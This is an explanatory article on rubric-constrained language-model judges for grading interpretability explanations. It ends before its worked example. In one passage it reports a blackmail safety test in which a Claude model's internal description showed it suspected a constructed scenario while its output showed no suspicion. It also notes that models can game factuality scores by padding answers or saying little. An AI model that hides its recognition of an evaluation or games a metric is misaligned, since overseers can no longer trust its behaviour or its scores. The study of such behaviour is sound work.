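# Rubric-constrained language-model judges for grading explanations

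## Judges, rubrics and explanations of what a model computes

A rubric-constrained judge is a language model that grades a text by answering a fixed list of narrow questions about it. A rule fixed before grading starts turns the answers into a score, and the model never rates the text as a whole. Researchers use these judges to grade work that an ordinary program cannot, such as medical advice, summaries and long reports. Interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, also needs such judges because AI systems now write explanations of other models' inner workings faster than people can check them.

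### Judges and rubrics

A *judge* is a language model that grades a text. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted to grade chat assistants' answers to open questions, which often have no reference answer. Rule-based programs can hardly grade such answers, and measures that count shared words work badly.

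Their judges worked in two ways. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it reads one answer and rates it from 1 to 10. Either prompt can include a reference answer, which helps with mathematics. Pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of texts, and 20 texts already make 190 pairs. Single-answer grading avoids this, but its scores can miss small differences and are likely to shift when the judge model changes.

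The other common form is pass or fail. In one version of the experiment in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had a judge pass or fail reports by an AI agent that had inspected an artificial cloud-computing environment for security weaknesses. The judge received each report together with an inventory of what the environment contained.

All of these are *free-form verdicts*, meaning overall judgments that the judge reaches by its own unstated standard. The prompt that Zheng and colleagues wrote for single scores lists criteria, including helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity, but it doesn't specify how inaccurate a creative answer can be or what separates a 6 from a 7. The model has to decide both each time. A pass-or-fail verdict is coarser than a score out of ten but not stricter, because the line between passing and failing is also unwritten.

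Asgari and colleagues also had the judge grade the same reports with a checklist, which had six questions per environment in the hand-written version. The judge answered each question Yes or No, and a report passed only if every answer was Yes. This rule is called *all-must-pass*. The judge did not give the verdict itself, because one line of code could compute it from the answers. Other rules add up weighted points or tolerate one failure.

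*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) separates the questions further by sending each criterion to the judge in a separate call, to lower the risk that the judge's impression on one criterion affects its answer on another. For a yes-or-no criterion, the judge must return MET, UNMET or CANNOT_ASSESS with a short reason, and a published formula produces the score.

The list of questions, with its permitted answers, is the *rubric*, a term from educational measurement that people use loosely. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), requires a rubric's criteria to be stated in words, organized, split into independent units, and each designed for reproducible checking. The survey also follows educators in distinguishing holistic rubrics, which yield one overall judgment, from analytic ones, which score several dimensions separately,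 and atomic ones, in which every criterion is a yes-or-no proposition. Only atomic rubrics constrain a judge in the sense used here. A judge that is given a list of criteria and then asked for a grade is not constrained in this sense, because it still decides how to weigh them.

Each rubric question is about one *claim*, a statement in an explanation that can be true or false on its own. For example, "This part of the network detects the letter x and counts how often it has occurred" contains two claims, since the part could detect the letter without counting it. Someone therefore has to split the explanation into claims and write the questions before grading can start.

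Language-model judges moved from overall verdicts to checklists in about three years. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4, as a judge, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Overall scores and pairwise judgments became the normal way to evaluate chat assistants, but they gave little idea of why an answer had done well or badly. Chen and colleagues trace a gradual turn to explicit criteria, first as separate dimensions such as coherence and relevance, then as yes-or-no items. TICK, a 2024 system that generates a checklist for each instruction, was an early example of the yes-or-no kind. In 2026 Asgari and colleagues described a language model applying a rubric as the default grader for open-ended work. They also report that developers increasingly write rubrics as yes-or-no checklists and use them both to test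 models and to reward them during training.

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, is an example of a large rubric. According to *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025), it has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria, or just under ten per conversation, and is the work of 262 physicians across 60 countries. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), which calls each criterion a rubric, explains that each one states a single expectation and carries a positive or negative number of points. A grader records whether the response met it. The score is the credit earned divided by the total of the positive points.

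Criteria written by experts can still be hard to answer with yes or no. For *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, two physicians reviewed the criteria of 200 HealthBench cases and kept only the criteria with a clinically meaningful pass-or-fail boundary. They removed criteria about style, such as conciseness. After the review, eight of the 200 cases had no criteria left.

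### The explanations to be graded

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer and token position, it produces a long list of numbers called an *activation*. The layers consist of attention heads, which carry information from one position to another, and MLP layers, which transform the information at each position separately. A *component* is one attention head or one MLP layer, and a *circuit* is a set of components that together carry out one task. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) collects published circuits that range from 8 to 64 attention heads.

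An *interpretability output* is a text that describes what a model, or part of it, computes or represents. The shortest kind is the feature label, which describes a feature, a recurring pattern in a model's activations. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks each activation into a few entries from a large learned dictionary. To label a feature, they typically show a language model the passages in which the feature is most active and ask what these have in common. An invented but typical label is "names of months, mostly in dates". Even this short label contains two claims, that the feature is active on names of months and that these names are mostly in dates.

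A role description is a statement of what one component does within a circuit. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, assembled 84 small circuits with such descriptions. In one of the circuits, the model outputs, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the input x, a, x, c the right outputs are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. An MLP layer marks each position according to whether its token is an x, and an attention head in the next layer averages those marks over all positions up to the current one. The head's description is "Aggregates prefix fraction by attending over previous positions". The roles sound less like arithmetic in models trained on ordinary text. The best-known circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and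 researchers call some of its heads "name movers" because they copy the right name to the end of the sentence.

Written descriptions of activations are newer. A *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, is a pair of models. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from those words alone. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation close to the original. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that when a Claude model was partway through a rhyming couplet, the description already mentioned "rabbit", the word that would end the rhyme. The paper also describes a safety test that gave a Claude model the chance to blackmail an engineer. One description from that test included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although the model's output expressed no suspicion.

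Research reports are the longest explanations and mix the most kinds of content. A short example is an AI agent's record of its work on the running-fraction circuit. The agent, which Khan and colleagues built to investigate circuits, first measured the outputs of the MLP layer. The outputs for x were about 2.65 away from those for other letters, which were less than 0.1 apart from each other. The agent proposed that the layer detects x. It then replaced the layer's output on an x with the output from another letter, a technique called activation patching, and reported a normalized effect of about 0.97. It concluded that the hypothesis held. A grader has to check the measurements, the account of the experiment and the conclusion, which might not follow from the numbers even if they are all correct.

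### What makes them hard to grade

Haklay and colleagues note that explanations of what a model computes are hard to grade because they are open-ended, vary between runs of the same system, and can be equally valid while differing in framing or level of abstraction. Often nobody has a true explanation to compare them with.

Two correct explanations can use different words, as they do for the MLP layer in the running-fraction circuit. The agent wrote that the layer detects whether a token is x and "writes a consistent binary feature into the residual stream", which is the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. The human annotators wrote that it computes a feature for each position indicating whether the token there is x. A false explanation, that the layer computes a feature for each position indicating whether *any token so far* is x, would share far more words with the annotators'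 version than the agent's does. A program that counts matching words would therefore rank the false explanation above the agent's correct one, which is the main reason for using a language model as the judge.

Explanations can also be partly right. Khan and colleagues had their judges score each role description 0, 1 or 2, where 1 meant that the description captured the main role but included wrong statements about the mechanism. The judges could mark the agent's account of the whole task only right or wrong. The middle score is more informative than a bare fail, but someone who sees only a 1 cannot tell which statement was wrong. Suppose an explanation of the running-fraction circuit says that the MLP layer marks every x and the attention head *counts* them. A free-form judge might reasonably pass it, or give it 7 out of 10. A judge with a rubric could instead check whether the explanation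 says that the MLP layer marks each x (yes) and whether it says that the head computes a fraction (no). Under all-must-pass the explanation fails, and the second answer shows why.

Writing that second question requires knowing that the head computes a fraction. Khan and colleagues know this because they started from InterpBench, an existing collection of transformers (the standard design for language models) whose circuits are known. Each transformer began as a short program for one task. InterpBench's makers compiled the program into a transformer, then retrained it so that its weights looked more natural while its components kept their functions. Khan and colleagues could therefore trace every component back to a line of the original program. GPT-2 and Claude have no such program to check an explanation against. Anthropic likewise says it trains its NLAs on reconstruction because its researchers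 do not know what an activation encodes, so they cannot directly check whether a description of it is accurate.

"Is this a good explanation?" can therefore mean at least three things, and it matters greatly which one a judge is asked.

A high score may mean that the explanation is clear, detailed and plausible, which a judge can assess from the text alone. Several of the qualities in the 2023 prompts are of this kind, and it makes sense to include them when grading a chat assistant. But a false account of an attention head can be as clear and detailed as a true one.

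A judge may be asked whether an explanation matches some other text. That text can be a reference, as when Haklay and colleagues had GPT-5 match each of their agent's explanations to one of the descriptions that human researchers had published for the same circuit. It can also be a source. One NLA description said that the passage the model was reading contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", and anyone with the passage can see that it did not. If the description had said that the model was planning a rhyme, rereading the passage would not have shown whether that was true. For research reports, the natural source is the code and data behind them, and Khan and colleagues mention agents by Bai and colleagues (2026) that check interpretability findings against these. Language-model judges are best placed to answer questions of this kind because they have all the material.

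A correct explanation may also mean one that is true of the model, which a judge cannot establish by comparing texts alone. Haklay and colleagues studied an attention head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, that earlier work had described as a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. Their agent's experiments did not consistently find this, so they ran the model on 150 passages of ordinary text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Any competent judge using the published description as its reference would pass an explanation that called this a previous-token head, because only measurements on the model showed that the description was doubtful. Researchers can give a judge such measurements and ask whether they support a claim, but the available evidence can support a claim that is false.

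## Why an overall verdict is an unreliable score for an explanation

A judge can grade an explanation wrongly even when it has all the information needed to check it. The judges that Asgari and colleagues used had a complete inventory of each cloud environment, yet they gave most of the incomplete reports a passing overall verdict.

### The security-report experiment

The researchers built 12 synthetic environments, each with two planted weaknesses and several minor points that a report could mention or leave out. Each environment had six reports. Two were correct, and the other four had one flaw each: a missed finding, an invented finding, a finding on the wrong resource or an overstated impact. In total, there were 24 correct and 48 flawed reports. Because the researchers had planted every flaw, they knew the right grade for each report.

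In one environment, anyone on the internet could read a folder of payroll files, and the storage account kept no log of who read them. A report that described the open folder and left out the missing log was accurate but incomplete, so it deserved to fail.

Three Claude models served as judges. The free-form prompt told them to pass a report if it was "a correct findings report for this environment". In another version of the experiment, the judges rated each report from 1 to 5 on groundedness, completeness and actionability, with a pass mark of 5. The table gives the share of reports that each judge passed.

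| Judge | Correct reports, free-form verdict | Reports with a missed finding, free-form verdict | Correct reports, 1 to 5 scale with a pass mark of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 100% | 83.3% | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 56.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 75.0% | 79.2% |

Only 12 reports had a missed finding, so the difference between Haiku and Opus in the middle column is a single report. They differ much more in the last column, where Haiku passed 3 of the 24 correct reports and Opus passed 19.

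None of these reports explains what a model computes. The result may still apply to explanations of circuits, which can have closely similar flaws. An explanation can leave out a component, invent a role, assign the right role to the wrong attention head, or claim more than the experiment showed. Both tasks also require the judge to compare a text's several claims with a set of known facts. This is probably harder in interpretability, where a complete list of those facts rarely exists. The exact percentages are unlikely to transfer, since the environments are artificial and all three judges come from one developer.

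### The judge supplies its own standard

"Correct" can mean that every statement in a report is true, or that the report also leaves out nothing important. The researchers meant the second, but most of the verdicts on incomplete reports fit the first. A "Pass" alone doesn't show which meaning the judge used.

Listing criteria only partly constrains a judge, because the judge still decides how to weigh them and need not say how. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) uses the term *silent value completion* for giving a definite verdict without stating the extra premise it depends on. When criteria conflicted, judges without a reasoning step chose the text that won on more criteria, a rule the rubric did not contain. A frontier reasoning model also left its trade-offs unstated when it graded actual responses. Such verdicts can match a human's even when they do not follow from the rubric.

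Researchers can estimate how much of a judge's overall verdict comes from outside the stated criteria by having the judge also score each criterion separately, then testing how well those scores predict the verdict. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) fits two regressions, one using a weighted sum of the criterion scores and one that also allows their squares and products, and uses the better fit. In earlier results that it cites, the criterion scores explained 74% of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts but only 10% in DeepSeek-R1-32B's. Some of the unexplained variance must be random rather than due to unstated criteria, and both models are now old. Still, verdicts are hard to interpret when the judge's own criterion scores leave 90% of their variance unexplained.

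Judges also disagree about what matters. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had two frontier models grade the importance of details from medical consultations. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.177, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two models that followed a written rubric reached 0.662. The gap is large, but the rubric may not explain all of it, because the second comparison also used a different pair of models and a different set of details.

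### Nobody asked about omissions

The free-form prompt in the security experiment never mentioned completeness, and Asgari and colleagues say this is why incomplete reports passed. Adding the word to the prompt may not be enough to fix the problem.

Fox and colleagues tested judges on clinical notes of the kind that AI systems now draft from doctors' consultations. They built 500 pairs of notes, with each pair identical except for an error in one note. In 298 pairs the flawed note lacked a fact from the consultation, and in 202 it contained an added or altered statement. They mainly measured how often a judge with access to the transcript scored the flawed note below the intact one, where 0.5 is chance. Eight judge designs achieved between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

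The likely reason is that the judge can compare a false statement with the transcript, whereas an omission leaves no text to compare. Asking "Is anything missing?" therefore doesn't direct the judge to anything specific. Consistent with this explanation, rewording the question and repeated voting changed how often the judges flagged notes as incomplete but hardly improved their ability to tell incomplete notes from complete ones.

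Listing the facts in the transcript first and then checking the note for each one did help. On ten notes where this method and the best overall judge disagreed, a physician agreed with the method every time, although the physician was also a co-author. Even so, the method found only about a quarter of the incomplete notes, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. Human reviewers may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as plain errors.

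One result from the security experiment seems to point the other way. On the 1 to 5 scale, which named completeness, Sonnet never gave a 5 to a report that missed a finding. This may be because each inventory is a list of a few lines that a judge can go through item by item, while a consultation is a long conversation in which nobody has marked the facts that matter.

Every sentence in an explanation of a language model can be true while the explanation leaves out something important. For example, an explanation of the name-completion circuit could describe the name-mover heads accurately but omit the heads that detect which name has occurred twice. Only someone who already knew about those heads would notice the omission.

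### A pass mark means different things to different judges

The pass mark for the security reports was 5, but nobody had defined a 5, so the pass rate reflected how readily each model gives its top score. Changing the mark does not solve this. When Sonnet graded reports that missed a finding, 95.8% passed at a mark of 3, 58.3% at 4 and none at 5, but a mark of 5 also failed 44% of the correct reports.

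Similarly, two judges that give pass-or-fail verdicts can have the same accuracy but err in opposite directions. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models mark 600 answers to very hard exam questions as correct or incorrect, after giving them the right answers. Average accuracy was 96.5%, but when the judges erred, some mostly passed wrong answers and others mostly failed right ones. The share of errors that were false passes shifted by up to 56.1 percentage points when the researchers switched models, and fell by 28.9 points when they used detailed prompts.

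The accuracy figure is somewhat inflated, because for 553 of the 600 answers, the researchers counted the verdict reached by at least 90% of their judge designs as correct.

The numbers on a scale also influence judges, independently of the descriptions attached to them. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reports a test that kept the description of each level but reversed the numbering. A judge that used only the descriptions would have chosen the same levels as before, apart from the usual variation between repeated gradings of the same text. The reversal affected every judge tested to some degree, and the effect also appeared on a ten-point scale.

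Overall scores make comparisons noisy. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found noise of 0.41 to 1.24 points on a 0 to 5 scale, depending on the benchmark. The median improvement among the reported results it examined was 0.28 points, smaller than the noise on any of the benchmarks. Someone who compares two interpretability agents by their average score could easily mistake noise for progress. The paper attributes this limit to scoring texts one at a time on a scale, not to language models as such. On matched material, the models were more consistent with themselves than human experts were.

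### One number cannot show which claim failed

Khan and colleagues' judges scored each role description 0, 1 or 2, and readers could not tell from the score which statement was wrong. A finer scale has the same limit. An explanation that invents a role and one that leaves out a component can both get 3 out of 5. These mistakes would need different fixes, but the developers of an AI agent can't tell from an average over a hundred such scores which one the agent tends to make.

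Asking the judge to also name the main fault works badly when a text has several. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) began as a study of how language models fail at reasoning problems, in which a classifier put each failure into one category. The most common category appeared to be "compositional collapse", where a model notices a necessary part of the problem but later drops or misapplies it.

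In 50.1% of the failures, more than one category applied. The classifier ran its tests in a fixed order and kept a single label, so the result depended on the order. Swapping two tests changed the most common category for eleven of the twelve models. Across the six orderings that could make a difference, the share of failures labeled as collapse varied by fifty percentage points. A separate yes-or-no answer for each category would have recorded all the faults.

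### Judges may favor text like their own

A judge may come from the same model family as the system whose explanations it grades. If familiar phrasing raises the judge's scores, that system will get higher marks whether or not its explanations are true. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) lists self-preference and preference for the judge's own model family among the known faults of judges, but it cites earlier work for this and does not measure either one.

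Adding more judges might not help, because models from different developers can still have overlapping training text, similar training on human preferences and the same stylistic habits, so a whole panel can agree for the same wrong reason. In one test on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the majority vote of 17 judges was wrong about 23% of the time. That figure includes errors of every kind, so it doesn't show how often the judges were wrong for a shared reason.

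*Ask Which, Not How Good* provides some indirect evidence about model families. After adjusting for how each judge uses the scale, it found 2.17 times more disagreement between judges from different families than between judges from the same one. Related judges evidently grade alike, but this does not show whether they also favor explanations written by models in their own family, so this cause has less direct evidence than the other four. A judge may also pass an explanation because it has already learned the published answer, especially when the circuit is famous.

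### Agreement between judges is not agreement with experts

If judges disagree because nobody has written down a standard, a written list of criteria should make them agree more. Jeong (2026) found a large effect of this kind in *OpenBioRQ*, a set of 12,553 biomedical research questions that have no answer key because they are unsolved. When judges scored answers on a few abstract dimensions, the Spearman correlation between them was 0.35, where 1 means that two judges ranked the answers identically.

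Jeong then had a strong model write five to eight specific criteria for each question and froze them before grading. One question was whether treatments that target the brain's waste-clearance system can prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. One criterion for that question was that the answer acknowledge that no such treatment had entered clinical trials for the disease. With these criteria, the correlation rose to 0.82.

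Both figures describe agreement among language models. Jeong left the comparison with medical experts to future work, so the checklists may have made the scores more accurate or only more alike. Elsewhere in *OpenBioRQ*, two models judged whether cited papers supported the claims that cited them and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.755, but in a preliminary check by non-experts, agreement between people and models was only 0.29 and 0.51.

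*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues that, in general, a judge's consistency does not limit how valid its scores can be, or vice versa. For example, a judge that gave every explanation a 3 would be perfectly consistent but useless for telling good explanations from bad ones.

*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) compared language-model judges with a lawyer, using texts from court cases that are closer to interpretability outputs than security reports or medical answers are. The researchers trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation, then used two automatic techniques to pick out the passages, called *rationales*, that were supposed to explain each prediction. Another lawyer also chose passages from the same ten cases, which made 30 sets of passages in all. The first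 lawyer and three open-weight language models judged whether each set, taken together, supported a finding of violation and whether it was sufficient to reach one.

Agreement with the expert ranged from a kappa of −0.23, which is worse than chance, to 0.40. The best figure, for Llama 3.1 70B on sufficiency, had a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.71. With 30 documents and one expert, the study cannot show whether these judges were nearly useless or fairly good. Newer models might do better. The study concludes that nobody should take such verdicts at face value.

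The study also shows that two models can agree with each other far more than either agrees with the expert. When the prompt included edited examples of the expert's own assessments, agreement on sufficiency was 0.87 between Gemma and Mixtral, but 0.21 between Gemma and the expert and 0.19 between Mixtral and the expert.

A language model and an expert can reach the same verdict for different reasons. In one case the passages were fragments such as "the city . 6 . on an", and the expert rejected them as random words. Gemma, given no examples, also rejected them, but its stated reason was that they described a property dispute rather than an interference with private or family life. The agreement statistics count this case as a success because the verdicts match.

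### Where an overall verdict does better

A list of questions covers only what its writer thought of. To test this, Asgari and colleagues added to each inventory a real weakness that the checklist writers had not thought of, and never showed them the longer inventories. One report per environment omitted that weakness, and the hand-written questions caught none of these reports. A judge that gives an overall verdict can at least object to something unexpected.

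That freedom is unlikely to help much with omissions, since the free-form judges passed most of the reports that lacked even a planted finding. It should help more with faults that are visible in the text. Suppose an agent's report on the running-fraction circuit gives the effect of activation patching as 0.97 in one paragraph and 0.097 in another. A judge answering only questions about the roles of the two components would miss the contradiction, but a judge that considered the whole report might notice it.

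An overall verdict can also reflect how serious a fault is. If an explanation describes both components correctly but gives the wrong number for a layer, most readers would still accept it, but a checklist with a question about the layer number would fail it under all-must-pass. Such strictness can reject many faithful responses. On one set of texts with human labels, free-form verdicts passed about twice as many faithful responses as a ten-question checklist did.

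Overall ratings work well when judges rate only one thing. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had models rate the sentiment or toxicity of single sentences on a scale from 1 to 7, and the models' average ratings typically came within 0.11 points of the human average. Explanations of circuits contain many claims, and some can be true while others are false. A free-form reading of such an explanation is more useful as a source of objections, which a researcher can turn into new questions, than as a score.

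## Splitting an explanation into claims and writing the questions

To prepare a rubric for an explanation, someone splits the text into claims, drops those nobody could check, writes or selects the questions, sets the permitted answers, and freezes the list before grading starts. Language models can do much of this work, using methods researchers developed to check facts in biographies and long answers. Most evidence on how well these steps work comes from such texts, not from explanations of circuits.

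### Cutting the text into claims

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, wanted to measure how much of a model-written biography was true. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit. A sentence by ChatGPT contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. The researchers therefore split each biography into *atomic facts*, short sentences that each convey one piece of information. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, drafted the split, human annotators revised it, and other annotators checked each fact against Wikipedia. The score of a biography is

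score = (atomic facts that Wikipedia supports) / (all atomic facts)

and a model's score is the average over the biographies it did not decline to write. ChatGPT scored 58.3%.

The formula assumes that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because these roughly fit the assumptions. Circuits fit them less well, because an attention head's function matters more than its layer, and two experiments on the same head can give conflicting results.

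Annotators could also label a fact irrelevant, for instance when it depended on an earlier, unsupported fact. Explanations of circuits contain many such dependent claims. If no layer marks the letter x, the claim that a head averages those marks refers to something that doesn't exist, and a rubric needs a rule for grading it.

*VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with the times, places and other details needed to identify it. FActScore's method extracted everything and left pronouns unresolved, so one biography yielded "His notable film credits include The Game", which can't be checked without knowing who "his" refers to. VeriScore's extracting model also sees up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, so that it can replace pronouns with names.

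Three raters preferred VeriScore's claims to those of SAFE, an earlier method built on FActScore's prompt, in 93% of 360 comparisons. The test favored VeriScore, because the raters had to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore was designed to produce. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, running it with GPT-5.

Recent models seldom misstate a text when they split it into claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 claims from 15 responses and found one factual error, plus 13 claims that made no sense without their context. The wording of the splitting prompt may matter more. *CREDENCE* (2026) gave every model the same prompt because differences between earlier systems' prompts had created gaps of up to 0.14 in Semantic-F1, a score for how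 well the claims match in meaning. A comparison of two interpretability agents should therefore use the same prompt and model to split both agents' explanations.

### How splitting goes wrong

If a claim still contains two statements, a judge may accept it based on evidence for only one of them. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports a recurring error in which the checking model treated a statement with several parts as one unit and marked it as supported on partial evidence. For example, a judge could accept "The layer detects the letter x and counts how often it has occurred" based on evidence of detection alone.

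Splitting claims further is not always better, and there is no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, use the example of a claim that California and New York banned plastic bags. This can be split into one claim per state, and those can be split again until one of the claims is "California exists". A prompt in *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) contains a more practical rule, which is to split a conjunction when its parts could get different answers.

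Even this rule can lose information in explanations of circuits, because many of their claims are about connections. For example, "The head averages the marks that the MLP layer writes" might be split into "The MLP layer writes marks" and "The head averages its inputs". Both could be true even if the head reads from somewhere else, so the connection needs to remain as a separate claim. It is also likely to be the hardest claim to check. When Song and colleagues' annotators could not settle a claim about the world, one common reason was that no evidence confirmed the link between its parts.

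Claims can also lose context they need. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a sentence saying that John Smith supported government regulations on a podcast about electric vehicles. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" seems complete, but a fact-checker might find that he opposes regulation in health care and mark the claim false. To test for this problem, they propose writing a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, gathering evidence for each version separately, and comparing the verdicts. The missing context matters if the verdicts differ.

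The same thing could easily happen with attention heads. Suppose a report says that a head attends to the previous token *on repeated random text*. If the extracted claim omits the last four words, measurements on ordinary text might contradict it even though the report was right.

A language model that rewrites claims can silently correct them. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) avoids this by having the splitter copy claims word for word, so that the checker evaluates what the text asserts. But exact copying conflicts with adding necessary context, such as changing "it detects x" to "the MLP layer detects x". As a compromise, Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's splitting method, puts added context in square brackets so that a reader can see which words the splitter supplied.

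Hedges are harder to handle. The prompt in *EvoTrustRAG* removes them, which is reasonable for encyclopedic facts. But "the head may average the marks" is a weaker claim than "the head averages the marks", and removing "may" would penalize the more careful report if the head turned out to do something else. Keeping every "may" leaves claims that almost no evidence can contradict.

Trivial claims inflate a score even when every answer is correct. Song and colleagues found that SAFE had split one sentence about Longwood House, a museum, into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place". It also extracted "3.2 is a number" from another text. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *CORE* that models can exploit this by writing obvious or repetitive biographies, which could easily get more than 80% of their claims supported while conveying almost nothing. For example,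 repeating "Biden is a human" ten times would give a perfect score.

Their remedy is to filter the claims between splitting and checking. The filter starts from a list of statements that hold for almost any subject, such as "this person exists", and gives each claim a weight of −log *P*, where *P* is the claim's estimated probability given those statements. Obvious claims get almost no weight. The filter then keeps the set of claims with the greatest total weight, considering only sets in which no claim implies another. For circuits, the list might include "the head reads from earlier positions", which is true of nearly every attention head in a language model.

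### Dropping what cannot be checked

Some sentences contain nothing that could be true or false, such as Song and colleagues' example comparing a plant pigment to a superhero's cape. Under FActScore's method, such a sentence yields claims that no source supports, which lowers the score of a factually correct text. Claimify's first stage deletes sentences with no checkable content and removes the uncheckable parts of others. For example, it would cut only "elegantly" from "The circuit elegantly marks every x".

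People do not fully agree on what is checkable. In Metropolitansky and Larson's study, three annotators sorted sentences by whether they contained factual claims. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.44 in the first practice round and reached 0.72 only after they discussed their differences.

When the context doesn't resolve an ambiguity in a sentence, Claimify also discards the whole sentence, including the clear parts. This makes sense for fact-checking when the goal is to avoid false alarms. It's riskier when grading explanations, because a vague explanation would have fewer claims that could be marked wrong. Reporting the number of discarded sentences next to the score would at least make this visible.

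A claim should stay on the list if someone could check it, even when the available evidence is not enough to settle it. For example, "The head would still average the marks in a text of a million tokens" is either true or false, even if nobody has run the test.

### Coverage questions and support questions

Once the claims are separate, there are two ways to turn them into questions. They differ in whose claims the questions are about.

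A *coverage question* is a yes-or-no question about whether the explanation states a known fact. The facts come from splitting a reference, such as the program from which a circuit was compiled, into claims. The questions can therefore be written before any explanation exists, and the same ones are used for every explanation of that circuit.

In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) had experts follow rules for writing such questions for a benchmark of difficult problems. Each criterion had to test one thing, the criteria could not overlap, and together they had to cover the whole ideal answer. Each also had to contain the expected value, so that a judge could apply it without seeing the reference answer. For example, a criterion should read "Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters", because "Calculates the length of side AB" would leave the judge to work out the length. For the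 same reason, a coverage question about a circuit should say what the head computes, not just ask whether the explanation describes the head's function. The researchers also tried the criteria on several judge models and rewrote any criteria that repeatedly drew low confidence.

A *support question* asks whether the evidence supports, contradicts or leaves open a claim in the explanation. Only the claim changes from one question to the next. *EvoTrustRAG* includes such a question and defines its three answers. "Supported" requires the evidence to entail the whole claim, including its quantities and any negation. "Contradicted" requires direct support for something incompatible with the claim. Everything else counts as "not enough information". The judge must also quote the passage it relied on, so that a person can notice when a claim was marked as supported based on evidence about a different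 component.

Song and colleagues started with three possible answers but merged "contradicted" and "inconclusive" because annotators found only 9 of 320 claims contradicted, compared with 135 inconclusive. The two are worth keeping separate in interpretability, because a researcher should correct a claim that an experiment contradicts but test one that no experiment has addressed.

Support questions take more compute because their number grows with the length of the text. *VeriFastScore* (2025) reports that VeriScore extracts 23 claims from an average response of 14 sentences. VeriScore makes one call per sentence to extract claims, then one search and one check per claim, for a total of about 60 calls and 100 seconds. A grader that already has the evidence for a circuit could skip the searches, leaving 37 calls.

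Either kind of question can be gamed if used alone. An explanation can satisfy coverage questions by including many claims, true and false. Suppose a head averages the marks, and an explanation says that it averages them, counts them and copies the latest one. A judge that checks only for the averaging will answer yes. Support questions would catch the two false claims.

They in turn reward explanations that say little. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can raise its FActScore by writing fewer facts or declining to answer. An explanation of the running-fraction circuit that says only "The MLP layer marks each x" makes one claim, and the evidence supports it.

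VeriScore penalizes short answers by combining the share of claims that are supported, *P*, with a measure of quantity, *R*. *R* is the number of supported claims divided by *K*, the median number of claims per response in that domain, capped at 1. The score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). If *K* is 20, a response with a single supported claim has *P* = 1 and *R* = 0.05, and scores about 0.10. But *R* depends only on how many claims are supported, not which ones, so twenty true remarks about the circuit's layer sizes would score 1. When a reference exists, coverage questions are a better defense because they name the facts that matter.

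Using both kinds of question does not prevent padding. Adding trivial truths to an explanation leaves the answers to the coverage questions unchanged and raises the share of claims that are supported, so a filter like CORE's is still useful.

The last step is to freeze the list of questions before anyone reads the explanations. Someone who has already read an explanation may write questions to fit it, for example by asking about "combining" marks because the explanation used that word. Coverage questions can be frozen completely. Support questions depend on claims that are unknown in advance, but the splitting prompt, the rule for dropping sentences, the question wording, the permitted answers and the evidence can all be fixed. Splitting should also be finished before the judge gives its first answer, so that nobody divides or merges claims to change a result.

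### A worked example

The running-fraction circuit is small enough to show all seven questions for one explanation. After x, a, x, c, the MLP layer's marks are 1, 0, 1, 0, and the attention head averages them to give 1/2. The following explanation is invented:

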